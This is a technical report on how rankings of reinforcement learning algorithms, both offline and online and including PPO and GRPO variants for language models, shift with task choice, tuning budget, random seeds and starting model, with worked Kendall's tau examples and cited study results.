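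## How rankings depend on the choice of tasks and the amount of tuning

More seeds make a comparison more precise, but only for the tasks and settings that the researchers chose. The ranking might change with other tasks or a longer search for good settings. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to run a much larger benchmark than usual and check what rankings smaller ones would have produced.

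In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. This took nearly a million GPU hours, or about six hours per agent.

### Learning from stored data

PPO, DQN and SAC normally learn online, which means that the agent acts, sees what happens and learns from it. In offline learning, the agent gets a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything out while it trains. This is useful when trial and error would be slow, expensive or unsafe. Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to find a good policy, while imitation learning copies the recorded behaviour. JumpStart covers both, and these algorithms matter most for its results:

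- Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the recorded action. A filtered version, BCP, copies only the recordings with higher returns.
- ACT copies short sequences of actions instead of single ones.
- DT (decision transformer) predicts the actions that would lead to a return the user asks for.
- BCQ, IQL and CQL estimate returns, as DQN does, but each has a way to avoid relying on estimates for actions that the data don't contain.

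The datasets cover 57 Atari games and 57 continuous control problems, such as walking through a maze. The recordings come from people, trained agents and hand-written programs. One environment can have several datasets, so a "task" means an environment paired with one dataset. Omi and colleagues normalise scores against the average return in the recordings, so a score above 1 means that the agent did better than its data.

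### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Omi and colleagues compare rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which checks whether two rankings put each pair of algorithms in the same order. If there are no ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (number of pairs)

Suppose one benchmark ranks four algorithms in the order A, B, C, D. The four algorithms form six pairs, and the table shows how well four other rankings would agree with that order.

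| Other ranking | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 6 | −1 |

The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ, so a τ of 0 means that half the pairs agree, as they would on average in a random order. In the ranking A, B, C, D, swapping C and D lowers τ as much as swapping A and B, although only the second swap changes the winner. The rankings from two benchmarks can therefore have a high τ even when the benchmarks rank different algorithms first.

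### How much tuning a ranking needs

Omi and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately on each dataset, trying up to 200 configurations, and then looked at what a shorter search would have found. On the continuous control datasets, the first 25 to 50 configurations produced most of the improvement in the best score, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 configurations, while the best scores kept rising.

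The ranking of two algorithms can change late in tuning, even when their scores have nearly levelled off. Suppose algorithm A has reached 0.90 after 50 configurations and algorithm B has reached 0.88. If another 150 configurations raise A to 0.91 and B to 0.92, B overtakes A, although both were within 5% of their final scores after the first 50.

Tuning also changed the order of published algorithms. Omi and colleagues ran the original code for five of them with the published settings, or the closest available ones, and compared the results with their own tuned agents on 49 datasets. BCQ ranked above IQL with the published settings but below it after tuning, by both interquartile mean and optimality gap. The tuned agents also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

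Simple baselines may benefit most from tuning. Behaviour cloning was often near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but after tuning it finished near the middle on continuous control, and BCP came first on Atari. Beating an untuned version of behaviour cloning is therefore weak evidence that a new method is good.

#### Configurations or seeds

A researcher with limited computing time has to divide it between trying more configurations and running each one with more seeds. Omi and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of these combinations, or 83% after removing outlying configurations.

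These percentages depend on how widely the researchers searched. For most algorithms, the learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, a thousandfold range that probably includes some very bad values. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. It therefore makes sense to search first and run more seeds once the settings are reasonably good.

For the main results, Omi and colleagues averaged the best quarter of configurations, which relies less on luck than taking the single best. To check this, they also ranked the algorithms using runs with new seeds. The τ between the two rankings was 0.94 by interquartile mean and 0.83 by optimality gap, so about 3% and 8% of algorithm pairs changed order, respectively.

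The search ranges seem to have been wide enough. Good configurations would have tended to cluster at the edges if the best values had been outside the ranges, but Omi and colleagues found no consistent clustering there. The number of configurations was also nearly equal across algorithms, although 200 cover ACT's six hyperparameters more thoroughly than BCQ's eleven.

#### The cost of testing each configuration

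Omi and colleagues tested every agent for 100 episodes in a simulator. Testing 200 configurations of one algorithm on one dataset therefore takes 20,000 episodes. Someone who chose offline learning because real trials are dangerous couldn't tune this way, so the tuned ranking may not apply to them.

*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the tuning budget in test episodes instead. It tests a method called BGP on one maze task with 60 configurations and simulates a search that decides which configuration to test next. The expected success rate was 80% after 35 episodes and 84% after 200. Running 35 episodes takes little compute, but the researchers first had to train 16 agents for each configuration, or 960 in total. The experiment covers only one method, so it can't show how soon a ranking of methods would stabilize.

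People who can't tune can borrow settings from other tasks. For six of the algorithms, Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of configurations on other datasets and used the median of each numerical hyperparameter as a new default. On 25 held-out environments, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 with full tuning. The borrowed settings therefore gave about half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new environment.

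### Small suites with a different winner

ACT ranked first across all 57 continuous control datasets. To test whether it would also rank first on smaller benchmarks, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. They also estimated the result for 25 datasets.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a winner other than ACT |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
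| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

A benchmark of 10 to 15 datasets would be normal for a paper. The original evaluation of DT, for example, used 12 continuous control datasets. Another algorithm would have won on about a quarter of random benchmarks of that size, even with every algorithm heavily tuned. This count includes only benchmarks where another algorithm won by both interquartile mean and optimality gap, so the rate for a paper that uses only one of these measures is at least as high.

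Ranking a different algorithm first isn't always a serious error. The strongest algorithms often had similar overall scores, and picking the worse of two nearly equal algorithms loses very little performance.

The percentages also have to fall as the subsets grow, because larger subsets contain more of the full suite. A subset of 20 tasks already contains 35% of it, and a subset of all 57 would agree with it perfectly. The percentages therefore measure how quickly a sample comes to resemble this particular suite. Results on tasks outside the suite could be harder to predict.

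The full suite is also a selection of tasks. Omi and colleagues left out environments that every method they tried could solve easily, and nearly half of the continuous control datasets come from one collection of MuJoCo robot tasks. ACT ranks first on this suite, but another method might have won on a different set of 57 tasks.

#### Choosing tasks that favour an algorithm

Omi and colleagues also searched the 8,000 random subsets for ones that favoured particular algorithms. They found that ACT came clearly first on one subset of 12 datasets, DT on a subset of 10 and BCQ on another subset of 12, and any of these subsets could pass for an ordinary benchmark.

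Someone who tried five random suites of 12 datasets would have about a 74% chance (1 − 0.762⁵) of finding at least one with a winner other than ACT. Finding one that favours a particular algorithm would usually take more attempts, but a reader who sees only the final suite can't tell how many attempts were made.

Researchers can select favorable tasks without being dishonest. Henderson and colleagues warn that an algorithm designer's experience with particular environments may bias the reported results. If a designer develops an algorithm on five tasks, drops two where it never worked and publishes results for the other three, each decision may seem reasonable at the time. Researchers can reduce the risk by fixing the list of tasks before they develop the algorithm and reporting results for every task they tried.

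Researchers in other fields have started to measure how well a subset of tasks represents the full benchmark. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), which covers time series classification and language processing, notes that people rarely justify a subset by how well it preserves the full benchmark's ranking, and proposes a common procedure for testing this.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares several ways of choosing tasks. With random selection, Spearman's rank correlation with the full benchmark fell as low as 0.54. Like τ, this measure has a maximum of 1, but the two aren't directly comparable. Selecting tasks of medium difficulty gave average correlations above 0.85. Selecting the hardest tasks worked badly because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them.

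A task that every algorithm solves also does little to separate them. On one JumpStart dataset for Reacher, a simulated arm, even the generally weak CQL scored 1.029, compared with 1.030 for ACT. But a subset of tasks that reproduces the full ranking may still omit important results, such as the failures on hard Atari games that Lim and colleagues found were hidden by good averages.

### Different datasets, different leaders

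The full ranking combines five collections with very different results. The table gives interquartile means for three of the algorithms and the leader among all ten.

| Collection | Datasets | ACT | BCQ | BCP | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.25 | ACT |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | 12 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.69 | DT |
| Kitchen (a robot arm in a kitchen) | 3 | 2.13 | 0.16 | 1.69 | ACT |
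| PointMaze (a moving point in a maze) | 8 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.22 | BCQ |
| MuJoCo (mainly walking and balancing) | 28 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.03 | IQL |

Most of the leads within a collection are uncertain. On Adroit, the 95% intervals extend about 0.5 in each direction, much more than the gaps between the leading algorithms. Results on individual datasets are clearer. ACT beat BCQ by 0.80 to 0.29 on one large AntMaze dataset, while BCQ beat ACT by 0.77 to 0.46 in a U-shaped PointMaze. The ranking reversed even though both tasks involve finding a way through a maze. The intervals for these four scores extend no more than 0.05 in either direction, which is too little to explain the reversal.

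Switching from continuous control to Atari changed the rankings even more. CQL ranked last on continuous control but third of five on Atari, where its interquartile mean was 0.91 and BCQ's was 0.05.

#### Who made the recordings

Omi and colleagues also grouped the continuous control datasets by who or what produced the recordings: people, scripted programs, agents trained with reinforcement learning, those agents combined with a planning program, or copies made by behaviour cloning. They ranked the algorithms within each group and compared the rankings. The average τ was about 0.17, which means that about 59% of pairs of algorithms kept their order from one group to another. For random groups of the same sizes, the average τ was 0.26, and 63% of pairs kept their order.

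The difference is modest, and the source of the recordings may not be the cause. All eight scripted datasets are from PointMaze, and all six that combine a planner with a trained agent are from AntMaze. The two groups therefore differ in environment and robot as well as source, and any of these could explain why a ranking fails to carry over between them.

Adroit allows a better test because it has human, cloned and expert recordings for the same four tasks. In Door, where the robot hand has to open a door, DT beat ACT by 1.23 to 0.06 on the cloned data, ACT beat DT by 0.52 to 0.04 on the human data, and they scored almost the same on the expert data. Only the recordings changed, so their source can clearly matter for a given task. It doesn't always matter, though. In Pen, where the hand has to turn a pen, DT and ACT scored within 0.05 of each other on both the cloned and the human data.

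#### Predicting the winner in a new environment

Most users need to know how well a ranking predicts performance on their own problem. Omi and colleagues tested this by leaving out all the datasets from one type of environment, ranking the algorithms on the rest, and comparing that ranking with the results on the omitted datasets. The average τ was 0.32, so about two-thirds of the pairs of algorithms were in the right order.

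The top three algorithms in the overall ranking included the actual winner for 47% of the new datasets, compared with an expected 30% for three picked at random out of ten. Someone who tried the top three and kept the best would score 0.09 below the winner on average, so even this fairly unreliable ranking makes a useful shortlist.

Omi and colleagues got better results by training a model to predict each algorithm's score from features of the dataset, such as the source of the recordings and the length of the episodes. The model's top three algorithms included the winner 63% of the time, and the average loss fell to 0.03. The model had only 57 datasets to learn from, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that it is easier to identify the best algorithm for a particular kind of dataset than the best algorithm overall.

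### Evidence from online learning

JumpStart's percentages apply only to offline learning. No study in this report repeats JumpStart's subset experiment with online agents, but smaller experiments show that online rankings also depend on the choice of tasks.

The clearest example is a comparison of SAC with MBPO, a version of SAC that learns a model of the environment and trains partly on experience generated by that model. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested both on six robot tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, with six seeds per task. The two suites use the same physics engine and have several similar tasks, including a hopping robot.

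MBPO learned faster than SAC and scored higher on the Gym tasks. On the DeepMind tasks, it did worse than SAC overall, and on six of them it never did better than a random policy, although SAC learned normally. Both algorithms used the same hyperparameters, and MBPO kept its Gym settings on the DeepMind tasks. Those settings may have suited Gym better, but several attempts to fix the problem didn't consistently close the gap.

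MBPO had about a thousand citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had tested it on the DeepMind suite. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the tests required so much computing time. One of their experiments on six tasks would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics card with the original MBPO program, compared with about four days with their faster version.

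#### A lead that doesn't depend on the tuning budget

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) compares SAC with six variants that learn value estimates differently, across different tasks and tuning budgets. SAC learns these estimates from single steps of stored experience. Two of the variants use longer stretches of experience, which are fresh in SAC-λ and stored in SAC-λ-R.

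The study tested about 64 random configurations of each algorithm on each of 14 tasks, for a total of roughly 27,000 runs. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, SAC-λ-R had the highest expected score at every tuning budget, and SAC-λ came second. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, no variant clearly beat SAC, and SAC-λ did clearly worse.

More tuning therefore didn't change which algorithm led on continuous tasks, but changing the type of task moved SAC-λ from above SAC to below it. The result for SAC-λ-R is more convincing because Kleuker and colleagues centred the search on settings they had tuned for ordinary SAC. The leading algorithms in JumpStart often performed more similarly, so tuning could more easily change their order.

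An algorithm with a strong overall lead can still depend on tuning in one task. SAC-λ-R ranked fourth or better on every task when Kleuker and colleagues judged each algorithm by its best configuration, but it dropped to seventh on Mountain Car when they used the interquartile mean over all the configurations.

#### Two versions of the same tasks

Sometimes the tasks change without researchers noticing. Meta-World is a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and its MT10 benchmark trains one agent on ten of them. New reward functions later replaced the original ones. In a task where the arm has to pick up an object and move it, the reward for success fell from around 1,200 to 10 per step.

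McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that papers had compared scores from the two versions as if the versions were the same. They retrained three algorithms with each set of rewards, using ten seeds. The table gives success rates on MT10 as percentages.

| Algorithm | Published comparison | Original rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
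| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

SM came last in the published comparison but first with either set of rewards. The τ between the published ranking and the one with the new rewards is −0.33, because two of the three pairs changed order. With the new rewards, SM's lead over MOORE is 1.7 points and may be due to chance, but its lead over PaCo is 11.3 points.

The rewards may not explain the whole difference. McLean and colleagues reimplemented the algorithms, and their PaCo scored well below its published result with both sets of rewards. They also took the hyperparameters from the original papers, and settings chosen for one set of rewards may not suit the other. Still, SM's published score closely matches its score with the original rewards, so the published comparison probably put SM at a disadvantage.

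#### A field without a shared suite

Comparing published scores is even harder when papers use different tasks. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) reviews a recent family of methods that produce an action by gradually transforming random noise. If an agent can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a policy of this kind can represent both options instead of averaging them and steering into the obstacle.

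Many of the offline methods in this family use the D4RL datasets, and some newer ones use a suite called OGBench. Nahim and colleagues found no such common suite for the online methods. FPO and PolicyFlow were tested on MuJoCo Playground and the DeepMind Control Suite, while ReinFlow was tested on Gymnasium's robot tasks, a kitchen task and a set of manipulation tasks. Gymnasium is the successor to OpenAI Gym, so FPO and ReinFlow were tested on different families of tasks, the same two between which the ranking of MBPO and SAC reversed. Their published scores therefore can't show which method is better, and finding out would require running both on the same tasks.

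## Comparing reinforcement learning methods for language models

Researchers use reinforcement learning to make trained language models better at tasks such as mathematics, writing code and following instructions. An Atari agent usually starts with random weights, so almost everything it can do at the end comes from the training being compared. A language model already has many abilities before reinforcement learning starts, which affect which method looks best.

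### Prompts, answers and graders

The language model is the policy. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the observation is the prompt plus everything written so far. A task is a set of prompts, such as several thousand mathematics problems.

A grader usually gives the reward at the end of the answer. For mathematics, the grader can be a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. For qualities such as helpfulness, it is usually a reward model, a second network that learns to predict people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference model.

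All of this adds to the base configuration. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), published in November, lists the settings that all its methods shared. They include:

| Part of the experiment | Setting |
|---|---|
| Training software | verl |
| Training length | 1,000 steps |
| Answers per prompt | 8 |
| Longest answer | 2,560 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math models, 6,144 for a DeepSeek model |
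| Sampling temperature in training | 1.0 |
| Grader | Math-Verify, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise |
| Testing | Every 50 steps, with four answers per problem |
| Final score | The version of the model that did best on 10% of the test problems, scored on the other 90% |

The temperature controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. The length limit matters because a model that needs 4,000 tokens to solve a problem gets no reward under a limit of 2,560, even if its reasoning is sound. The step in the last row keeps lucky test results out of the final score, just as running new seeds after tuning does.

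### How PPO and GRPO judge an answer

PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) both calculate an advantage for each token. They make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

PPO gets its advantages from a value network. If V_t is the network's estimate of the return just before token t, and r_t is the reward after it, then:

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

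A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how much PPO relies on rewards rather than the value network's estimates. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the value network is often about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation.

GRPO does without a value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

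A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. As *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO therefore encourages a pointless remark in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

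PPO can be more selective about which tokens it penalizes. Suppose its value network starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each of these answers, and the estimate for the second answer drops to 0.1 after an arithmetic mistake. With γ and λ both 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the current estimate, so it is −0.5 for every token up to and including the mistake, and −0.1 afterwards. With λ = 0, the mistake gets −0.4, the final token gets −0.1 and all the others get 0. This penalizes the mistake much more precisely, but only if the value network correctly lowers its estimate there.

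GRPO's formula leaves choices to the programmer. For example, calculating the standard deviation by dividing by n − 1 instead of n gives advantages of about ±0.87 for the same four answers. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. With one correct answer out of eight, the correct one gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 when half the answers are correct. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the two values are 0.875 and 0.5. Three other relatives of GRPO come up often:

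- DAPO changes the clipping. PPO and GRPO typically stop encouraging a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the model wrote the answer, and DAPO raises this limit, often to 28%. It also skips prompts where all the answers have the same reward.
- GSPO applies the limit to the probability of the whole answer instead of each token.
- CISPO limits how much weight a token can have, but keeps learning from tokens beyond the limit.

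### Changing the method in a shared harness

Trinity-RFT, a package for training language models, separates these choices much as BenchMARL does. According to its *Configuration Guide*, the algorithm section of the configuration file sets how the program calculates advantages, KL penalties and a term for randomness. A second section sets the starting model and the answer length, and a third sets the prompts, temperature and grader. A user can therefore change the advantage function without changing anything else.

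In Trinity-RFT, replacing the algorithm name `grpo` with `ppo` may change more than the advantage formula, because the framework uses the named algorithm's defaults for any functions the user doesn't specify. For instance, it has separate settings for a KL penalty in the reward and one in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) specifies a version of PPO that puts the penalty in the reward, where it also affects the advantages, while the original GRPO puts it in the loss. To test the effect of the advantage formula alone, the user has to specify the other functions and keep them the same.

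The defaults can also change the amount of training data. In Trinity-RFT, the number of answers per prompt defaults to one, but GRPO needs at least two. The default training batch is the number of prompts times the number of answers per prompt. With 32 prompts per step, GRPO would train on 256 answers if it used eight per prompt, while PPO would train on 32 at the default. Setting eight answers per prompt for both removes this difference.

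AReaL, another training package, goes further in treating PPO and GRPO as one method. In AReaL's *Configurations*, the separate GRPO configuration is only a placeholder kept for compatibility with older code, and the value network is optional. The shared settings include limits on training steps and on samples, both marked "for benchmarking purposes only". The random seed defaults to 1, so three runs of an unchanged file all use the same seed.

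### Which method won in 2026

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026), the most recent comparison with repeated runs, tests a new method called MCPO against GRPO with five seeds on one starting model and three on another. MCPO was the clear winner, scoring higher on all six mathematics benchmarks with every seed. These 48 wins come from only eight pairs of runs, each scored six times, but if the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all eight pairs less than 1% of the time.

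The size of the gain is much less certain. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, MCPO's lead ranged from 8.9 to 17.4 points on MiniCPM5-2B-Base. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it was 1.2 points with one seed and 7.9 with another. A paper that ran each method once could have reported any of these leads.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) also reports that its own method, CompPO, consistently beat GRPO. Over five seeds, CompPO finished with 61.4% accuracy and GRPO with 53.8%, and every CompPO run beat every GRPO run. CompPO also led at each of three learning rates. If each run is scored at its best point instead of its end, the lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 5.5, because GRPO lost more accuracy late in training.

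Both papers introduced the method that won. Results are less consistent for CISPO, which several groups have tested. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that CISPO and GSPO both clearly outperformed DAPO on a model with 8 billion parameters. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found that CISPO did worse than DAPO and GSPO on Qwen3-8B-Base. On one group of four benchmarks, CISPO averaged 30.5, DAPO 34.6 and GSPO 35.1. On another four, the averages were 51.3, 54.3 and 53.7, in the same order. *CorrGRPO* (2026) reports almost no difference on four programming benchmarks, with 50.3 for CISPO and 50.7 for DAPO.

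Another study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), compared eight training methods in one codebase. The smallest starting model, with half a billion parameters, solved 19.6% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark before training with CISPO and 0.15% afterward.

Li and Khatri and colleagues probably tested different versions of CISPO. Li kept the ratio of new to old token probabilities between 0.8 and 1.2, which clipped 73–85% of tokens. Khatri and colleagues used no lower limit and tried upper limits of 4, 5 and 8, which all worked about equally well. Li's result is therefore weak evidence against the version that Khatri and colleagues recommend. The disagreement with *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* is harder to explain, since the two studies differ in their starting models, training data and scoring.

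The ranking of PPO and GRPO also varies between studies. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools in several languages, with the same rewards and budget for both methods. Models trained with GRPO made the correct call 66.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for PPO. In *AgentArk* (2026), where both methods used the same reward model, PPO was slightly ahead in most settings, for example by 53.4% to 52.7% on GSM8K. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found a near tie on an arithmetic puzzle, with scores of 0.575 for GRPO and 0.567 for PPO.

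Short training runs may not show differences between methods. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested several variants of GRPO on a model with 1 billion parameters for 80 steps, and the differences between variants were no larger than those between seeds. The variants might have differed more in a longer run.

### When the starting model decides the result

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning greatly improved a Qwen model but barely helped a Llama model. One proposed reason is that Qwen tended to write words like "wait" and "verify" before training. If so, the training mostly strengthened a behavior that Llama lacked.

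Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, studied this dependence by changing one technique at a time in a single harness, ROLL. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an aligned version with further training in reasoning and following instructions. They trained the models on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks.

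Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, as DAPO does, helped the aligned models but did little for the base models and sometimes harmed them. The base models rarely reached the original limit, with only about 0.3% of their tokens clipped. The best limit also depended on model size, at 0.28 for the larger aligned model and 0.32, the highest value tested, for the smaller one.

The best way to average the loss also depended on the kind of model. GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. DAPO gives every token equal weight. Liu and colleagues found that equal weights worked better for base models, while GRPO's averaging worked better for aligned models in most settings. A paper that tested only one kind of model could therefore recommend a method that works worse for the other kind.

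Liu and colleagues combined two of the techniques that had worked for base models into Lite PPO, which beat both GRPO and DAPO on base models. But they had chosen the techniques using the same models and benchmarks, which gives Lite PPO an advantage. Their published configuration also lists only one seed, and the shaded bands on their learning curves show how much a run fluctuates over time, not how much separate runs differ.

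A starting model can also be too weak for a method to work. *WinDOM* (2026) trained models to find buttons and other items on a screen. GRPO failed on a 2-billion-parameter base model because most of the model's answers were in the wrong format. After a supervised warm-up, three GRPO runs with different seeds finished within 0.9 points of each other.

Li varied the size of the starting model while keeping the model family and most of the software the same. On GSM8K, a version of GRPO scored 32.5% with the half-billion-parameter model, just below supervised training on worked solutions at 34.0%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored highest, at 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised training. Li didn't run GRPO on the two larger models.

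The clearest reversal in Li's study is among methods that learn from a fixed set of answers. When model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, nine of the ten pairs of these methods changed order. Supervised training fell from first to last, and SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, rose from last to first.

Much of this reversal comes from how answers were graded. Li's main scores count an answer only if it is in the expected format, and by that rule SimPO beat supervised training by 85.8% to 76.4% on the largest model. Li also reports that under a more flexible rule, SimPO loses 4.9 points and supervised training gains 3.9, which leaves them at 80.9% and 80.3%. Someone whose software needs a strict format may prefer SimPO, but these scores don't show that it made the model better at mathematics than supervised training did.

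### Noise in testing and noise in training

A language model can give different answers to the same problem, so its score varies even when its weights stay the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine published models 20 times each. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, with the most variation on small benchmarks such as AIME, where one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

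Other test settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers moved them by up to 8. One model scored 22.2% on AIME in one testing program and 17.7% in another. If two papers each tested their own model, their scores could easily differ by this much without either method being better.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models from many papers under one set of rules. The table shows some of their results as percentages of problems solved. Each AIME score is an average over ten tests.

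| Starting model | Model after reinforcement learning | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

Most methods that started from the DeepSeek model brought no significant gain, although DeepScaleR did. Gains were much larger for methods that started from the Qwen base models, at least on MATH500. But a large gain may not be hard to get from a weak starting model. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the 7B mathematics model scored 82.9% on MATH500, higher than Oat-Zero. The rows also differ in training method and data, so the starting model isn't the only possible reason for the pattern.

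These tests used one finished model from each project, so they don't measure how much the results vary with the training seed. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports three training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for the average over several benchmarks, but 5.1 points for AIME alone.

The choice of score can determine whether a new seed changes the winner. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, by the chance that at least one of k answers to an AIME problem is correct:

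| Seed | One answer: Cue-GRPO | One answer: GRPO | 256 answers: Cue-GRPO | 256 answers: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

Cue-GRPO won with all three seeds when it had 256 attempts, but with only one seed when it had a single attempt. The main experiment used that seed, 42. Readers who saw only that experiment would have had no reason to doubt the single-attempt result.

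The effect of training length can also depend on the seed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) kept GRPO the same and compared three reward rules, with three seeds for each. The rule that gave credit only for exact answers came last with every seed when training stopped at 180 steps. With one seed, though, its score rose from 0.249 to 0.318 when training continued to as many as 312 steps, passing a rule that had led it by 0.059.

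Researchers also need to check that their repeated runs differ. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with DPO, another method that learns from pairs of answers, and it scored 51.18% each time because the software ignored the new seeds and shuffled the data in the same way. After Li fixed this, three new runs averaged 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the original score was more than three standard deviations above the new average.

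### Fitted curves in place of repeated runs

Repeating the largest runs may cost too much. Khatri and colleagues trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Five copies of that run would have used more computing time than the 400,000 or so GPU-hours of their whole study. Instead, they fitted a curve to each run's progress:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of problems solved after computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the share that the run approaches as C grows, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

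The curve separates learning quickly from reaching a high ceiling. Khatri and colleagues trained the same model with answers of up to about 14,000 tokens and of up to about 32,000. The shorter limit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542, while the longer one gave 0.645, 1.89 and 11,272. If both runs start at 0.40, a value chosen here for illustration, the curves give these scores:

| GPU-hours | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
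|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.565 | 0.443 |
| 20,000 | 0.606 | 0.583 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.631 |

The longer limit performs much worse at first but overtakes the shorter one at about 28,000 GPU-hours. Someone comparing the two at 5,000 GPU-hours would have picked the wrong setting for a large run.

Khatri and colleagues used these curves to build a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The choices mattered less within the full recipe than they had when tested separately. For example, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version but made little difference in the finished recipe. Replacing CISPO with DAPO also barely changed the ceiling, but it made training less efficient. A method's advantage may therefore depend on which problems the rest of the recipe already fixes.

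Fitting a curve to a run's scores can partly replace repeating the run. Each point comes from 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, which keeps testing noise low. A curve fitted to many points also depends less on luck than a single final score does. In Khatri and colleagues' largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

If all the points on a curve come from one training run, an unlucky seed that sends the model in a poor direction early on will affect every later point. The curve may still fit them perfectly. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) therefore bases its uncertainty estimates on three training seeds and treats the tests within a run as dependent.

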